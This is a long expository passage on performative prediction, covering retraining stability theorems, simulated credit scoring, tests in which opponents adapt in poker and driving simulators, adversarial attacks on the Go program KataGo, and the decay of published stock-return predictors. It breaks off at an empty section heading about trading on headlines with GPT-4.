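If retraining settles on a stable choice, it recovers most of what the company lost by relying on the old records. With k = 0.5, earnings rise from 0 to 22.2 out of a possible 25. The forecasts have no errors at the stable choice, so a developer who looks only at forecast errors has no reason to search for the other 2.8.

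Retraining can also fail because it changes x too much in one step. If the company moves only halfway from its current x to the value that is best on the new records, x settles even with k = 1.5. Starting from 10, x goes to 2.5, then 4.4, then 3.9, and approaches 4. This stops the swings, but the company still ends up at the stable choice and earns 8 instead of 12.5.

### The condition for settling

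Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ/β

The response strength ε is the farthest the data can move when the deployed model changes by one unit. The distance moved is the smallest average shift per record that would turn the old set of records into the new one.

The other two quantities describe the loss. μ measures how sharply the average loss curves upward around its minimum. If μ is large, models away from the minimum have clearly higher loss, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far. β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when a record moves by one unit, so with a larger β, the same change in the data can shift the model more.

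The proof starts with two models a distance d apart. Deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope rises by at least μ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/μ. If one of the two models is the stable one, retraining doesn't change it and brings the other to within βεd/μ of it. When εβ/μ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, so ten retrainings cut it by a factor of at least 1,000.

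In the bookseller example μ and β are both 1 and the response strength is the size of k, so the theorem gives exactly the limit found above. No higher limit would hold in general, because for any μ and β there are cases just beyond this one where retraining fails. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs the loss to be curved. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ, where ε is positive. If θ is positive then y is positive, and the best fit to the new data is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1. The model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response, because the loss is a straight line in θ and its minimum moves to the opposite end whenever y changes sign.

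A bank can add curvature by penalising large parameters during training. This makes retraining more likely to settle, but the model usually fits the data less closely. Curvature also limits how far the stable model can be from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 2Lε/μ, where L is the most the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. For the bookseller with k = 0.5, this limit is 10, while the true distance is 1.67. The limit is a poor estimate of the distance, but it shows why retraining is good enough for a bank whose customers barely respond to its model.

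### Simulated loan applicants

The 2020 paper tested the theorem on a simulated bank. The data came from a credit-scoring competition on the website Kaggle and covered 18,357 people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. The researchers used ten features of each person and let applicants change three: the share of their available credit in use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. The bank used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of default.

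Each applicant wants a lower risk score, but changing a feature has a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best compromise is

new feature = old feature − ε × the model's weight on that feature

The features are measured in standard deviations, so if the model puts a weight of 0.2 on open credit lines and ε is 1, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.2 standard deviations. A larger ε makes features easier to change, so applicants change them more.

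The researchers ran the simulation with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for 0.01, because with the researchers' penalty μ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, which puts the limit below 0.03. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and never settled when it was too large. In a version with only two features that could both be manipulated, it settled close to the optimal model with ε at 25 and swung back and forth with ε at 100. Retraining may therefore still work for a bank whose customers respond more strongly than the theorem allows. In another run, with ε at 80, the model's accuracy stayed close to 70 per cent.

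This response does unusually little damage. Every applicant's features change by the same amount, so every score falls by the same amount, and the deployed model still ranks applicants correctly but has the wrong cutoff. Real applicants differ in how easily they can close a credit line or pay down a card, and those differences would change the ranking too.

The code of WhyNot, a software package that includes the simulation, shows two further simplifications. First, in the paper's version, applicants return to their original features before responding to each new model, although the package has a setting that lets earlier changes persist. Second, the changes applicants make never affect whether they repay, so every response is gaming. A real customer who pays down a card to impress the bank may also become more likely to repay. The simulation also leaves out the effect of higher interest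 rates on default. It is a good test of the mathematics, but the researchers chose its values of ε, and it doesn't measure how strongly any bank's customers respond.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar credit-scoring experiment with more flexible models. The researchers think retraining leads the model to rely less on the features applicants can manipulate and more on the others. That would explain why retraining can calm the cycle, since applicants gain little by changing a feature that hardly counts. But the bank also loses whatever the feature used to reveal about honest applicants.

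### Fitting for the response in advance

If the bank already knows what form the response will take, it may not need several rounds of retraining. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider models that sort cases into two classes, where the prediction itself changes the probability of the outcome:

new probability = a × old probability + b

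The constants a and b can depend on which class the model predicts. If the bank knows them, it can use the original records to calculate how each candidate model would perform after launch, and then choose the best. Kirev and colleagues prove that if enough data can bring an ordinary classifier arbitrarily close to the best of its type, it can also do so when the model changes the data in this way. They report that the method helped on credit, income and synthetic data. They also show that no method can succeed if the data may respond in any way, so this one depends on knowledge that a bank probably has to gain from earlier deployments.

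A calculation with their formula shows that the optimal model need not be good for customers. Suppose the bank still lends to people it predicts will default, but charges them more, and that this raises their probability of default from p to 0.8p + 0.2. For a borrower with p = 0.48, a prediction of repayment will be right 52 per cent of the time. A prediction of default will be right 58 per cent of the time, because the higher charge makes the borrower more likely to default. The model with the lowest performative risk therefore predicts default, and it gains accuracy by causing some of the defaults it predicts. A bank that wants fewer defaults has to include that goal in the loss function.

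### When the world is also changing by itself

So far the data have changed only in response to the model. A real bank also lives through recessions and changes in the law. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of shift:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

In round t, a share α_t of the data comes from a distribution P_t that the model does not affect. The rest responds to the model as before. Retraining now keeps up with the stable model if

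ε < μ/((1 − α)β)

where α is the smallest share of unaffected data in any round. This is easier to satisfy than the original condition, because the unaffected data act as ballast. Say the bookseller gets a quarter of its books from auction houses that take no notice of it, at a steady margin of 10. With k = 1.2, retraining used to drive the company away from its stable choice. Now each retraining sets x to 10 − 0.9x, and the company slowly settles at about 5.3.

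The part the model doesn't affect may also change. If the auction margin alternates between 10 and 2, the stable choice alternates between about 5.3 and 4.2, and each retraining targets the previous month's stable choice. Lee and Zrnic measure regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable model. They prove that the regret from retraining is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model has moved. This limit stays fixed however long the system runs if the outside world doesn't change, but it keeps rising if the world changes erratically, and retraining may then be of little use.

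They also study methods that search for the optimal model by deploying slightly altered versions to see how the data respond. A bank using such a method would deliberately lend under slightly different rules to learn from the results. Their upper bound on the regret grows with the number of parameters, the square root of the number of rounds, and the movement of the optimum, so a large outside influence makes the best model harder to follow. The bound holds only if the performative risk has a simple bowl shape. A strong response to the bank's own model can destroy that shape and make the best model harder to find.

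### Several systems retraining at once

The outside influence may come from other companies that are retraining too. Suppose n identical booksellers buy from the same sellers, and the margin is 10 − kX, where X is their total purchases. If they all retrain each month, each sets its purchases to the latest margin, so

next X = n × (10 − kX)

This settles only if nk is less than 1. With k = 0.5, one company settles at 6.67. Two companies that each start at 10 eliminate the margin, so they stop buying. The margin then returns, and they go back to 10. With three, the swings would grow if purchases could fall below zero. Each company still moves prices as much as it did alone, so one that had carefully measured its own effect would wrongly expect retraining to settle.

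The outcome also depends on the retraining schedule. If the two companies take turns, with the second retraining on prices that already reflect the first one's change, they settle at 5 each. Each company sees the other's purchases as an exogenous shift, although the other is reacting to the same prices. Lee and Zrnic's result for data that the model does not affect therefore doesn't apply to this kind of market.

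Because the bookseller's margin falls in a straight line, its purchases either settle or swing back and forth. A curved response can produce chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until two sequences no longer resemble each other. For example, a town might forecast how full its street festival will be. People stay away if they expect it to be empty or overcrowded, so a forecast of f, as a share of capacity, leads to attendance of 4f(1 − f). Each year the town uses the latest attendance as its new forecast. If it begins with 30 per cent, the next forecasts are 84, 54, 99 and 2 per cent. If it begins with 30.1 per cent, the first few years look almost the same, but after ten updates the forecast is 62 per cent instead of 4. Using several forecasters would not stabilise the forecasts if they all relied on the same attendance figures, because after one year they would all issue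 the same forecast.

The town could mistake this pattern for noise and collect more data, but that would not help, because nothing in the example is random and the town already measures attendance perfectly. It would do better to change its forecast by less each year. If it moves the forecast a quarter of the way towards the latest attendance, the forecast settles at 75 per cent, which is also the attendance that forecast produces.

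### Learning from the people a model helps

Some institutions make predictions to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes American school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those at risk. When the help works, students the model rated as at risk graduate, which makes the model look less accurate. It also complicates retraining, because a later version could learn that students with poor attendance usually graduate, but not that they graduate because the school helps them.

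In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem at job centres. Suppose the German employment service runs a trial in Bavaria, using a model to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and sending those people on training courses. It then wants to know how well the model will do in the rest of the country. The more Bavarians the service helps, the less their records resemble those of newly unemployed people elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on the resulting error that grow with the share of people whose records change. Adding more people to the trial doesn't remove this part of the bound unless that share also falls.

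The bounds allow for a very unlucky case where people in the trial behave in ways that confirm the predictions while everyone else does the opposite. That seems unlikely for a training course, which would presumably help people in Hamburg much as it helps people in Munich. The trade-off therefore limits what the employment service can guarantee when it knows little about the response. If it knew how well the courses worked, it could take their effects into account.

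Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the initial model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the changed records to estimate how many people respond. This is consistent with the theorem on retraining because the two deal with different situations. The bank in the theorem retrains on everyone its model affects and wants a model suited to the changed world, while the job centre retrains on one group it has already influenced and wants to draw conclusions about other people.

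The paper illustrates its bounds with official German labour-market records. One calculation uses the records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 per cent. From this the researchers calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's loss on the wider population exceeds its loss on the training records by at most about 0.3, of which 0.29 comes from the changed records. This bound is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69, and the true difference could be anything below the bound, including zero.

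These figures do not measure a train-test-deploy gap. The researchers fitted their own model to old records, so the 1,816 changes can't have been responses to its predictions. They also set the response strength, which is how far the data move when the model changes, equal to the 3 per cent share of people who changed, although the two are different quantities. In a second calculation, they simulated sending between 1 and 50 per cent of 41,585 people on courses and assumed that everyone who went found work. The bound rose as more people went, but the researchers had assumed the response, not measured it.

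Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise "a mere illustration" and say that a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. To measure the gap, a job centre would have to record each prediction and what it did in response. It would also need a comparison group, such as people who scored just below the cutoff for a course, who should otherwise be much like those just above it.

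## Games in which an improved policy does worse once opponents adapt

Games let researchers test two policies under the same conditions, which a job centre can't do because it can't repeat a year with a different model. In poker, for example, a researcher can deal the same cards to the old policy and the new one, give the opponents time to learn, and compare the results. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used this method in games and driving simulators to find out how often an update that looks good on a test does harm in use, so all of their evidence comes from simulation.

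### Three levels of response

Suppose a self-driving program is considering an update that makes it change lanes more often. Wang and colleagues calculate the gain from such an update in three ways. Write π for the old policy and π′ for the new one, M[π] for the surroundings that π produces, and R(π) for what other agents do after adapting to π:

direct gain = J(π′, M[π]) − J(π, M[π])

actor gain = J(π′, M[π′]) − J(π, M[π])

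strategic gain = J(π′, R(π′)) − J(π, R(π))

The direct gain holds the world fixed, so other cars follow the paths they took under the old policy, even if the program's car is now in their way. The actor gain lets the surroundings respond, but only in ways they already would have, such as a driver braking when the program cuts in. The strategic gain also includes changes in how others drive, such as closing gaps when one of these cars is alongside. It compares the two policies, each facing agents who have adapted to it, so the new policy is not penalized merely because others can learn.

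A bluff in poker shows why the length of the adaptation matters. Say the pot holds 2 chips and a player with a losing hand bets 1 more. The player wins 2 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds a share f of the time, the bluff earns on average

2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1

The old policy never bluffs, so it earns nothing with weak hands. Bluffing with them earns 0.8 against an opponent who folds 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the opponent learns, and folds 5 percentage points less often after each step. Bluffing still earns 0.65 after one step, so it would pass a trial that allowed only one step of learning, but it loses 0.4 after eight steps.

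### What happened in the simulations

Leduc poker is a two-player game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Wang and colleagues set up 30 decisions, each with a current policy and a fixed list of possible replacements. They scored each replacement with a test that took little compute, then measured the replacement's value after the opponents had adapted. As reported earlier, 2.5 per cent of the apparent improvements in this experiment reversed after one step of adaptation and 51.7 per cent after eight. The test therefore predicted the immediate result well but was nearly useless for telling which improvements would last.

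The researchers designed this experiment after seeing the results of an earlier one in Leduc, but used new decisions. A step is a unit of simulated learning, so the figures don't show how long a real deployment would take to reach the eighth step. In another experiment, built to isolate the effect of adaptation, an average of 95 per cent of apparent improvements reversed across three families of adaptive opponents. Such rates don't reflect the size of the losses.

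Wang and colleagues also examined which update a developer would choose. They used 30 decisions each from Leduc, the even simpler Kuhn poker, and a repeated stag hunt from the Melting Pot suite. In a stag hunt, players do best by cooperating on a large prize, but anyone who tries for it alone does badly. Options sometimes tied for best, so the researchers compared the set of best options on the test with the set of best options in use. The two sets had no option in common in 51 of these 90 decisions, which are the ones mentioned earlier.

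In the other 39 cases, at least one of the choices that scored best in the test was also among the best in deployment. Trivedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that under endogenous non-stationarity "test performance does not predict deployment performance". Test performance predicted the best choice in a good share of these cases, and in Leduc it predicted the direction of short-run changes very well.

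How much a developer loses by choosing wrongly depends on how close the options are. Suppose the test's estimate of each option's gain is off by at most ε. At worst, the estimate is ε too high for a worse option and ε too low for the best one. A developer who follows the test therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best choice, and chooses correctly whenever the best option leads the next by more than 2ε. If estimates can be off by up to 3 chips, the developer will pick the best option when it leads by 7 chips but might not when it leads by 5. Wang and colleagues call the loss from a wrong choice the regret of the decision and use it to judge testing methods.

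### Spending a few realistic tests

Realistic tests, in which opponents adapt, are expensive, so a developer may be able to run them on only a few candidates. The paper proposes a rule, PIVOT-KG, for choosing which ones to test. The rule uses past updates that have both cheap and realistic scores to estimate how far the cheap test tends to be wrong. For each candidate, it then divides the expected reduction in regret from a realistic test by the cost of that test, and picks the candidate with the highest result. After each test it revises its estimates, including those for similar candidates that it hasn't tested.

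Suppose the simpler test gives candidates A, B and C gains of 10, 9 and 2, and experience suggests that it overstates gains by about 4. The expected gains are then 6, 5 and −2. A realistic test of C would probably be wasted, because C would have to beat its estimate by more than 8 to become the best choice. If the developer already has a reliable estimate for A but not for B, it makes more sense to test B, because a result modestly above its estimate would change the decision.

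The baseline below assigns the same number of realistic tests at random. Units differ between games, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | Realistic tests | Regret, random | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot, long adaptation | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
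| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |
| HighwayEnv driving, original | 2 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.005 (−0.009 to 0.020) |
| HighwayEnv driving, redesigned | 4 | 0.044 | 0.006 | 0.038 (0.030 to 0.047) |

The rule clearly helped in Leduc and made almost no difference in Kuhn. The main Melting Pot comparison is unresolved because the interval includes zero, and with short adaptation the rule did worse than chance. The first HighwayEnv experiment and its repeat were also unresolved. The researchers then redesigned the task, using eight candidates instead of five and 120 new decisions, and found a large benefit. The other cars in that simulator react to the program but do not learn from it, so this result concerns the actor gain, not the strategic one. The main comparison in MetaDrive, a second driving simulator, was also unresolved.

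The choice of which candidates to test doesn't seem to explain the mixed results. In 97 per cent of the decisions in the three games, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most, the one that scored highest on the less realistic test and the one that performed best in use. But by the researchers' model, the noise in a realistic test was on average 14 times the gap between the top two candidates on the less realistic test, so a single realistic test often can't show which is better. Dealing the same cards to both policies helps, because luck that affects both cancels out when their results are compared.

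The rule also needs a record of earlier updates with realistic scores, which a company about to launch its first system doesn't have. The record covered 12 decisions in the first poker and Melting Pot experiments and 40 in the redesigned driving experiment.

### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

An earlier and more famous case of a strong policy losing to an opponent that had learned to beat it comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their program could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not inspect the network's internals.

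An opponent trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo won more than 97 per cent of games against it at superhuman settings. The opponent still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It won mainly by luring KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured all at once. It was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals but loses to an opponent that an amateur can beat, so no single ranking of strength could have predicted all three results.

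KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo held off the original attacker, but the researchers trained new attackers that beat it. One beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games by getting it to give away two stones needlessly, although this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

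For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version lost only a few per cent of games against the attackers it had trained against. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final version's computing power, beat it 81 per cent of the time when it searched 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so it is not penalised for the mistake during training.

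In July 2026 the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, won a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. But he had a two-stone head start in his first win, according to a Korean newspaper report, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Strong ordinary play with a head start could account for that win, so the match does little to show whether the ring attack still works.

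In the original Go experiment, the system stayed fixed while an opponent searched for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose this set-up because developers commonly deploy a trained model and leave it unchanged. KataGo did far worse against a determined attacker than against itself, but the experiment doesn't show that improving KataGo made its results worse, as the self-undermining claim requires. The nine rounds of defence come closer to showing this because KataGo changed between rounds. Those updates helped less than expected, but they didn't make KataGo worse. With deep search, the final version was still harder to attack than the original.

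Ordinary matches between agents do not always reveal differences in how exploitable they are. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports an example from *Legends of Code and Magic*, a digital card game that researchers use to compare programs. Agents that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each agent had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

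### Tests in which the counterparties adapt

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of interactions in the test and μ is the rule that turns the system's behaviour into a score. The evaluation is static if D is the same whatever policy π the developer tests. In an adaptive evaluation, which the paper calls dynamic, D becomes D_π, because the counterparties change their behaviour in response to π. Adding more tasks to a static test makes it broader but does not make it adaptive, because recorded opponents can't learn from the policy's play, for example to call its bluffs.

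The paper lists four things that designers of an adaptive test should specify. The bookseller from earlier sections, whose purchases drive up sellers' prices, can illustrate them.

- **The counterparties.** The designer has to decide what the simulated sellers can do, what they observe and how they update their prices, and should check this against real sellers.
- **The depth of mutual modelling.** Sellers may anticipate that the company will hold back to bring prices down, and the company may anticipate that they will anticipate it. A practical test has to cut this off somewhere.
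- **The equilibrium.** With k = 0.5, a company that keeps retraining on the latest prices settles at earnings of 22.2, while one that accounts for the sellers' response earns 25. The test has to specify which kind of outcome its score refers to.
- **Comparability.** Scores should be comparable between runs, systems and populations of sellers. A single run against one population is only a demonstration.

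Trivedi and colleagues ask for an equilibrium, but elsewhere in the paper they accept that societies may not reach one and that the equilibrium moves anyway. The Leduc results suggest that it would be more practical to require developers to report each score with the amount of adaptation the test allowed. A developer could report scores after increasingly long periods of adaptation and leave open whether the last was measured at equilibrium.

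Trivedi and colleagues list five methods, each with its own difficulty in matching real use:

| Method | Where the responses come from | What has to resemble deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated populations | Artificial actors whose policies change along with the system's | How the actors respond strategically |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | The participants, and how long they have to adapt |
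| Adaptive red-teaming | Attackers who learn from one attempt to the next | The attackers the system would attract |
| Reflexive signals | Structures such as prediction markets, whose results depend on the system's output | Who takes part, and what they stand to gain |
| Reweighted logs | Records from a system already in use | The conditions the new policy would create |

Reweighting logged data is of little use here. Suppose the logs come from a poker player who bluffed with 10 per cent of losing hands, and the new policy would bluff with 50 per cent. An analyst counts each recorded bluff five times to estimate how the new policy would do. But the recorded opponents often folded because they were facing someone who rarely bluffed. No reweighting can recover how they would respond to a player who bluffs with half of their losing hands. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that extending the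 method to strategic counterparties is an open problem.

Simulated populations can include such responses, but the simulated people may respond in the wrong way. If a navigation company had used AI agents in place of drivers in the road-choice experiment from the first section, it would have predicted that the wrong road would fill up. Sessions with real people avoid this problem, but few studies can run for the months or years that some habits take to change. Live experiments on a platform also have real users, but their results can be biased when users in one group affect those in the other.

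A test depends on how well its attacker learns, even when the counterparty is a program and the rules are known exactly, as in Go. In the nine rounds of defence, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The attacker from round nine beat every version, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. An attacker's win proves that a version has a weakness, but a tester who saw only the earlier attackers' poor results might have wrongly concluded that those versions were safe.

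According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing approach meets all four requirements. They note that tests for dangerous capabilities usually rely on scripted counterparties, and that most red-teaming happens in one round or in separate batches. An attacker in such a test has little chance to learn from the system's defences.

### Tests that go out of date

An adaptive test can become obsolete if the population it imitates changes. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this problem with agents built on language models. Each agent follows written strategies, and another language model proposes edits to them. When all the agents revise their strategies at once, a good edit can seem to fail because the opponents improved in the meantime, and a bad edit can seem to work because the opponents happened to play badly.

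The OASE method keeps an archive of recent versions of the whole population. It plays the current and edited strategies against the same archived opponents, with the same random events, and adopts an edit only if its average advantage exceeds a set margin. Using several past versions guards against edits that only exploit the opponents' current behavior.

One of the two experiments was a four-bidder auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids 75 per cent of what the item is worth to them. The agents started by bidding 90 per cent. With OASE they stayed close to the equilibrium over 15 rounds of revision, while agents that revised their strategies by reflecting on their own results drifted away from it. A check for better replies found that an agent among the drifting bidders could still gain 0.049 on average by deviating, compared with 0.010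 with OASE. In the other experiment, firms with private costs chose how much to produce. The final distances from equilibrium differed less there, at 0.065 with OASE and 0.077 without. In both experiments, agents made far fewer revisions with OASE.

However, the archived opponents do not respond to the edit under test. In the terms Wang and colleagues use, OASE estimates something like a direct gain, averaged over several past worlds. An edit could pass and still reverse after the other agents adapt to it. In Go, for example, the final KataGo from the nine rounds of defence could beat every attacker from the first eight, so it would easily have passed a test against that archive. But a new attacker, trained afterwards, beat it 81 per cent of the time.

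An archive is still useful for checking that a system hasn't forgotten how to handle old opponents. To look for new weaknesses, a developer also has to train new opponents against each major version. In Go, this took little compute compared with training the defender, but the attackers could play as many games against it as they needed. A company whose software deals with other companies' agents may have no copies of them to train or test with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where an agent may meet unknown counterparties. It lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. On a shared platform, the operator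 could require members to supply current versions of their agents for testing. On the open internet, nobody can require this, and a company may learn that its test population is out of date only when its system starts to do worse in use.

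## Trading signals that weaken as others adopt them

Stock markets provide evidence of adaptation outside simulators. A trading program's counterparties are other traders, and decades of price records show that profitable patterns tended to weaken once those traders learned of them.

Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $102, but most investors take weeks to work this out. The price just after the news is roughly an average of what investors think the share is worth, weighted by how heavily they trade. If investors who understand the news at once make up a fifth of that weight, the price goes to $100.40 and then drifts up to $102, so a trader who buys just after the news gains $1.60. Now suppose many investors adopt a program that interprets the news correctly, and informed investors make up four fifths of the weight. The price jumps to $101.60, and a buyer gains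 only $0.40. The program is as accurate as before, but trading on its output earns less. If buying and selling the share costs $0.40 in total, nobody has a reason to push the price the rest of the way to $102.

### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this kind of decline for 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a fact about a company, such as a recent rise in its share price, that research has linked to later returns. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

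They compared three periods: each original study's sample period (27 years on average), the roughly 56 months between the end of the sample and publication, and the years from publication to 2013.

| Period | Average monthly return | Decline from original sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

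The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average, so they differ slightly from the declines you would calculate from the middle column.

A researcher who tries many predictors will find some that worked only by luck. This overfitting makes returns fall as soon as the sample ends, even if no trader changes behaviour, and it should lower them equally before and after publication. Only returns after publication can reflect the effect of publication itself, so McLean and Pontiff subtract the 26% decline before publication from the 58% decline after it and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the published paper. In the terms used earlier, the months between the end of the sample and publication are the test data, and publication is the launch.

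The 26 per cent decline is an upper bound on overfitting because some of it may reflect adaptation by traders who learned of a pattern before publication. For the same reason, 32 points is a lower bound on the effect of traders learning of the patterns. Returns in the first year after the sample ended were about as high as in the sample, whereas a decline due to luck alone should have appeared immediately. This suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole 26 per cent, but McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

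Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have weakened every pattern whether or not anyone published it. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all predictors in the same month to remove such exogenous shifts. The declines were then 31 and 53 per cent, so the decline attributable to publication was about 22 percentage points instead of 32. Trading records also suggest that investors adapted. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned and short sellers bet more heavily against those with poor predicted returns, neither of which overfitting would cause.

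A trader who relied on the original studies would have faced a large train-test-deploy gap. But the average predictor still had a positive return before trading costs, so the figures don't show that traders lost money by using it. They also measure the effect of many traders learning the same pattern, which may differ greatly from the effect of one trader trading on it more heavily.

### Why the best predictors fell furthest

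If predictors weaken because their profits attract competitors, the most profitable ones should weaken the most, and they did. A predictor whose original monthly return was one standard deviation (about 0.4 percentage points) above average lost an extra 0.21 points after the sample ended.

Regression to the mean would produce the same decline. Suppose two predictors both have a true return of 0.4 per cent a month, but luck makes one appear to return 0.6 and the other 0.2. If both then earn 0.4, the measured return of the one that looked better falls by a third, even though nobody traded differently.

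The timing favours luck as the explanation, because the extra loss of 0.21 points had already appeared before publication. McLean and Pontiff also sorted predictors by t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. Predictors one standard deviation above average on this measure lost an extra 0.146 points before publication and 0.151 after it. If readers of the published papers had caused the extra loss, it should have grown much more after publication. McLean and Pontiff suggest that traders may have found the strongest patterns early, which is possible, but the result gives little support to the claim that signals weaken as others adopt them.

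### Disputes over size and cause

The estimates depend on which predictors are studied. A 2013 draft by McLean and Pontiff covered 82 and found that returns fell by about 10 per cent out of sample before publication and 35 per cent after publication. LeCompte, who summarises investment research for the website CXO Advisory, reports that Chen and Zimmermann estimated the bias in 172 published predictors at 13 per cent. If the same bias applied to the 97 predictors, traders' learning could account for up to 45 of the 58 points.

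A more serious challenge is that publication may not be what weakens published predictors. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) mechanically built 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without reference to any paper, and selected those with t-statistics above 2. After the original sample periods ended, these ratios kept 50 per cent of their returns, while 173 published predictors kept 52 per cent.

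Traders could still have caused both declines. Many of the strongest ratios captured the same themes as published research, such as corporate investment and share issues, so traders who acted on a published predictor may also have weakened similar unpublished ones. Chen and colleagues also examined the themes that worked best between 1963 and 1980. On average, their returns did not decline from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were typically 20 to 50 per cent of the original level. If the early returns had been luck, they would have faded from 1981, so something in the market must have changed later. It could have been traders learning from research, which is adaptation, or the spread of the internet, which would have happened anyway.

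Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tried to predict which of 72 published strategies would decline most. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. After publication the ratios fell by 43 per cent on average. The year of publication explained 30 per cent of the variation in the declines, and signs of overfitting, such as dependence on a few stocks, explained another 15 per cent. Measures of how easily other traders could exploit a strategy added almost nothing. These results seem to favour overfitting over copying by other traders, although the effect of publication year fits either explanation, since later researchers may have searched harder for patterns and later traders may have copied them faster.

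Evidence from abroad is also hard to interpret. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading protect the patterns elsewhere. That would fit the conditional version of the self-undermining claim, in which counterparties need a practical way to respond. But if researchers found most of these patterns in American data, overfitting would also have lowered returns mainly there.

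The best evidence for adaptation comes from *Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026), which examines 34 of McLean and Pontiff's predictors that rely on company accounts. Earlier studies usually waited months before forming a portfolio, so accounts released on 9 March might affect a portfolio only from the end of June. Ivković and Zekhnini instead identified the day each set of accounts was released and looked at the three days around it. Before a predictor was published, prices moved a little in those three days and then drifted for a long time. After it was published, most of the adjustment happened within days.

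Overfitting can't easily explain a stronger reaction on days the original researchers never examined. The accounts still contained useful information, but prices now reflected it before a trader following the original method would buy. For some predictors, though, the short-term reaction stayed the same or reversed.

### Trading on headlines with GPT-4

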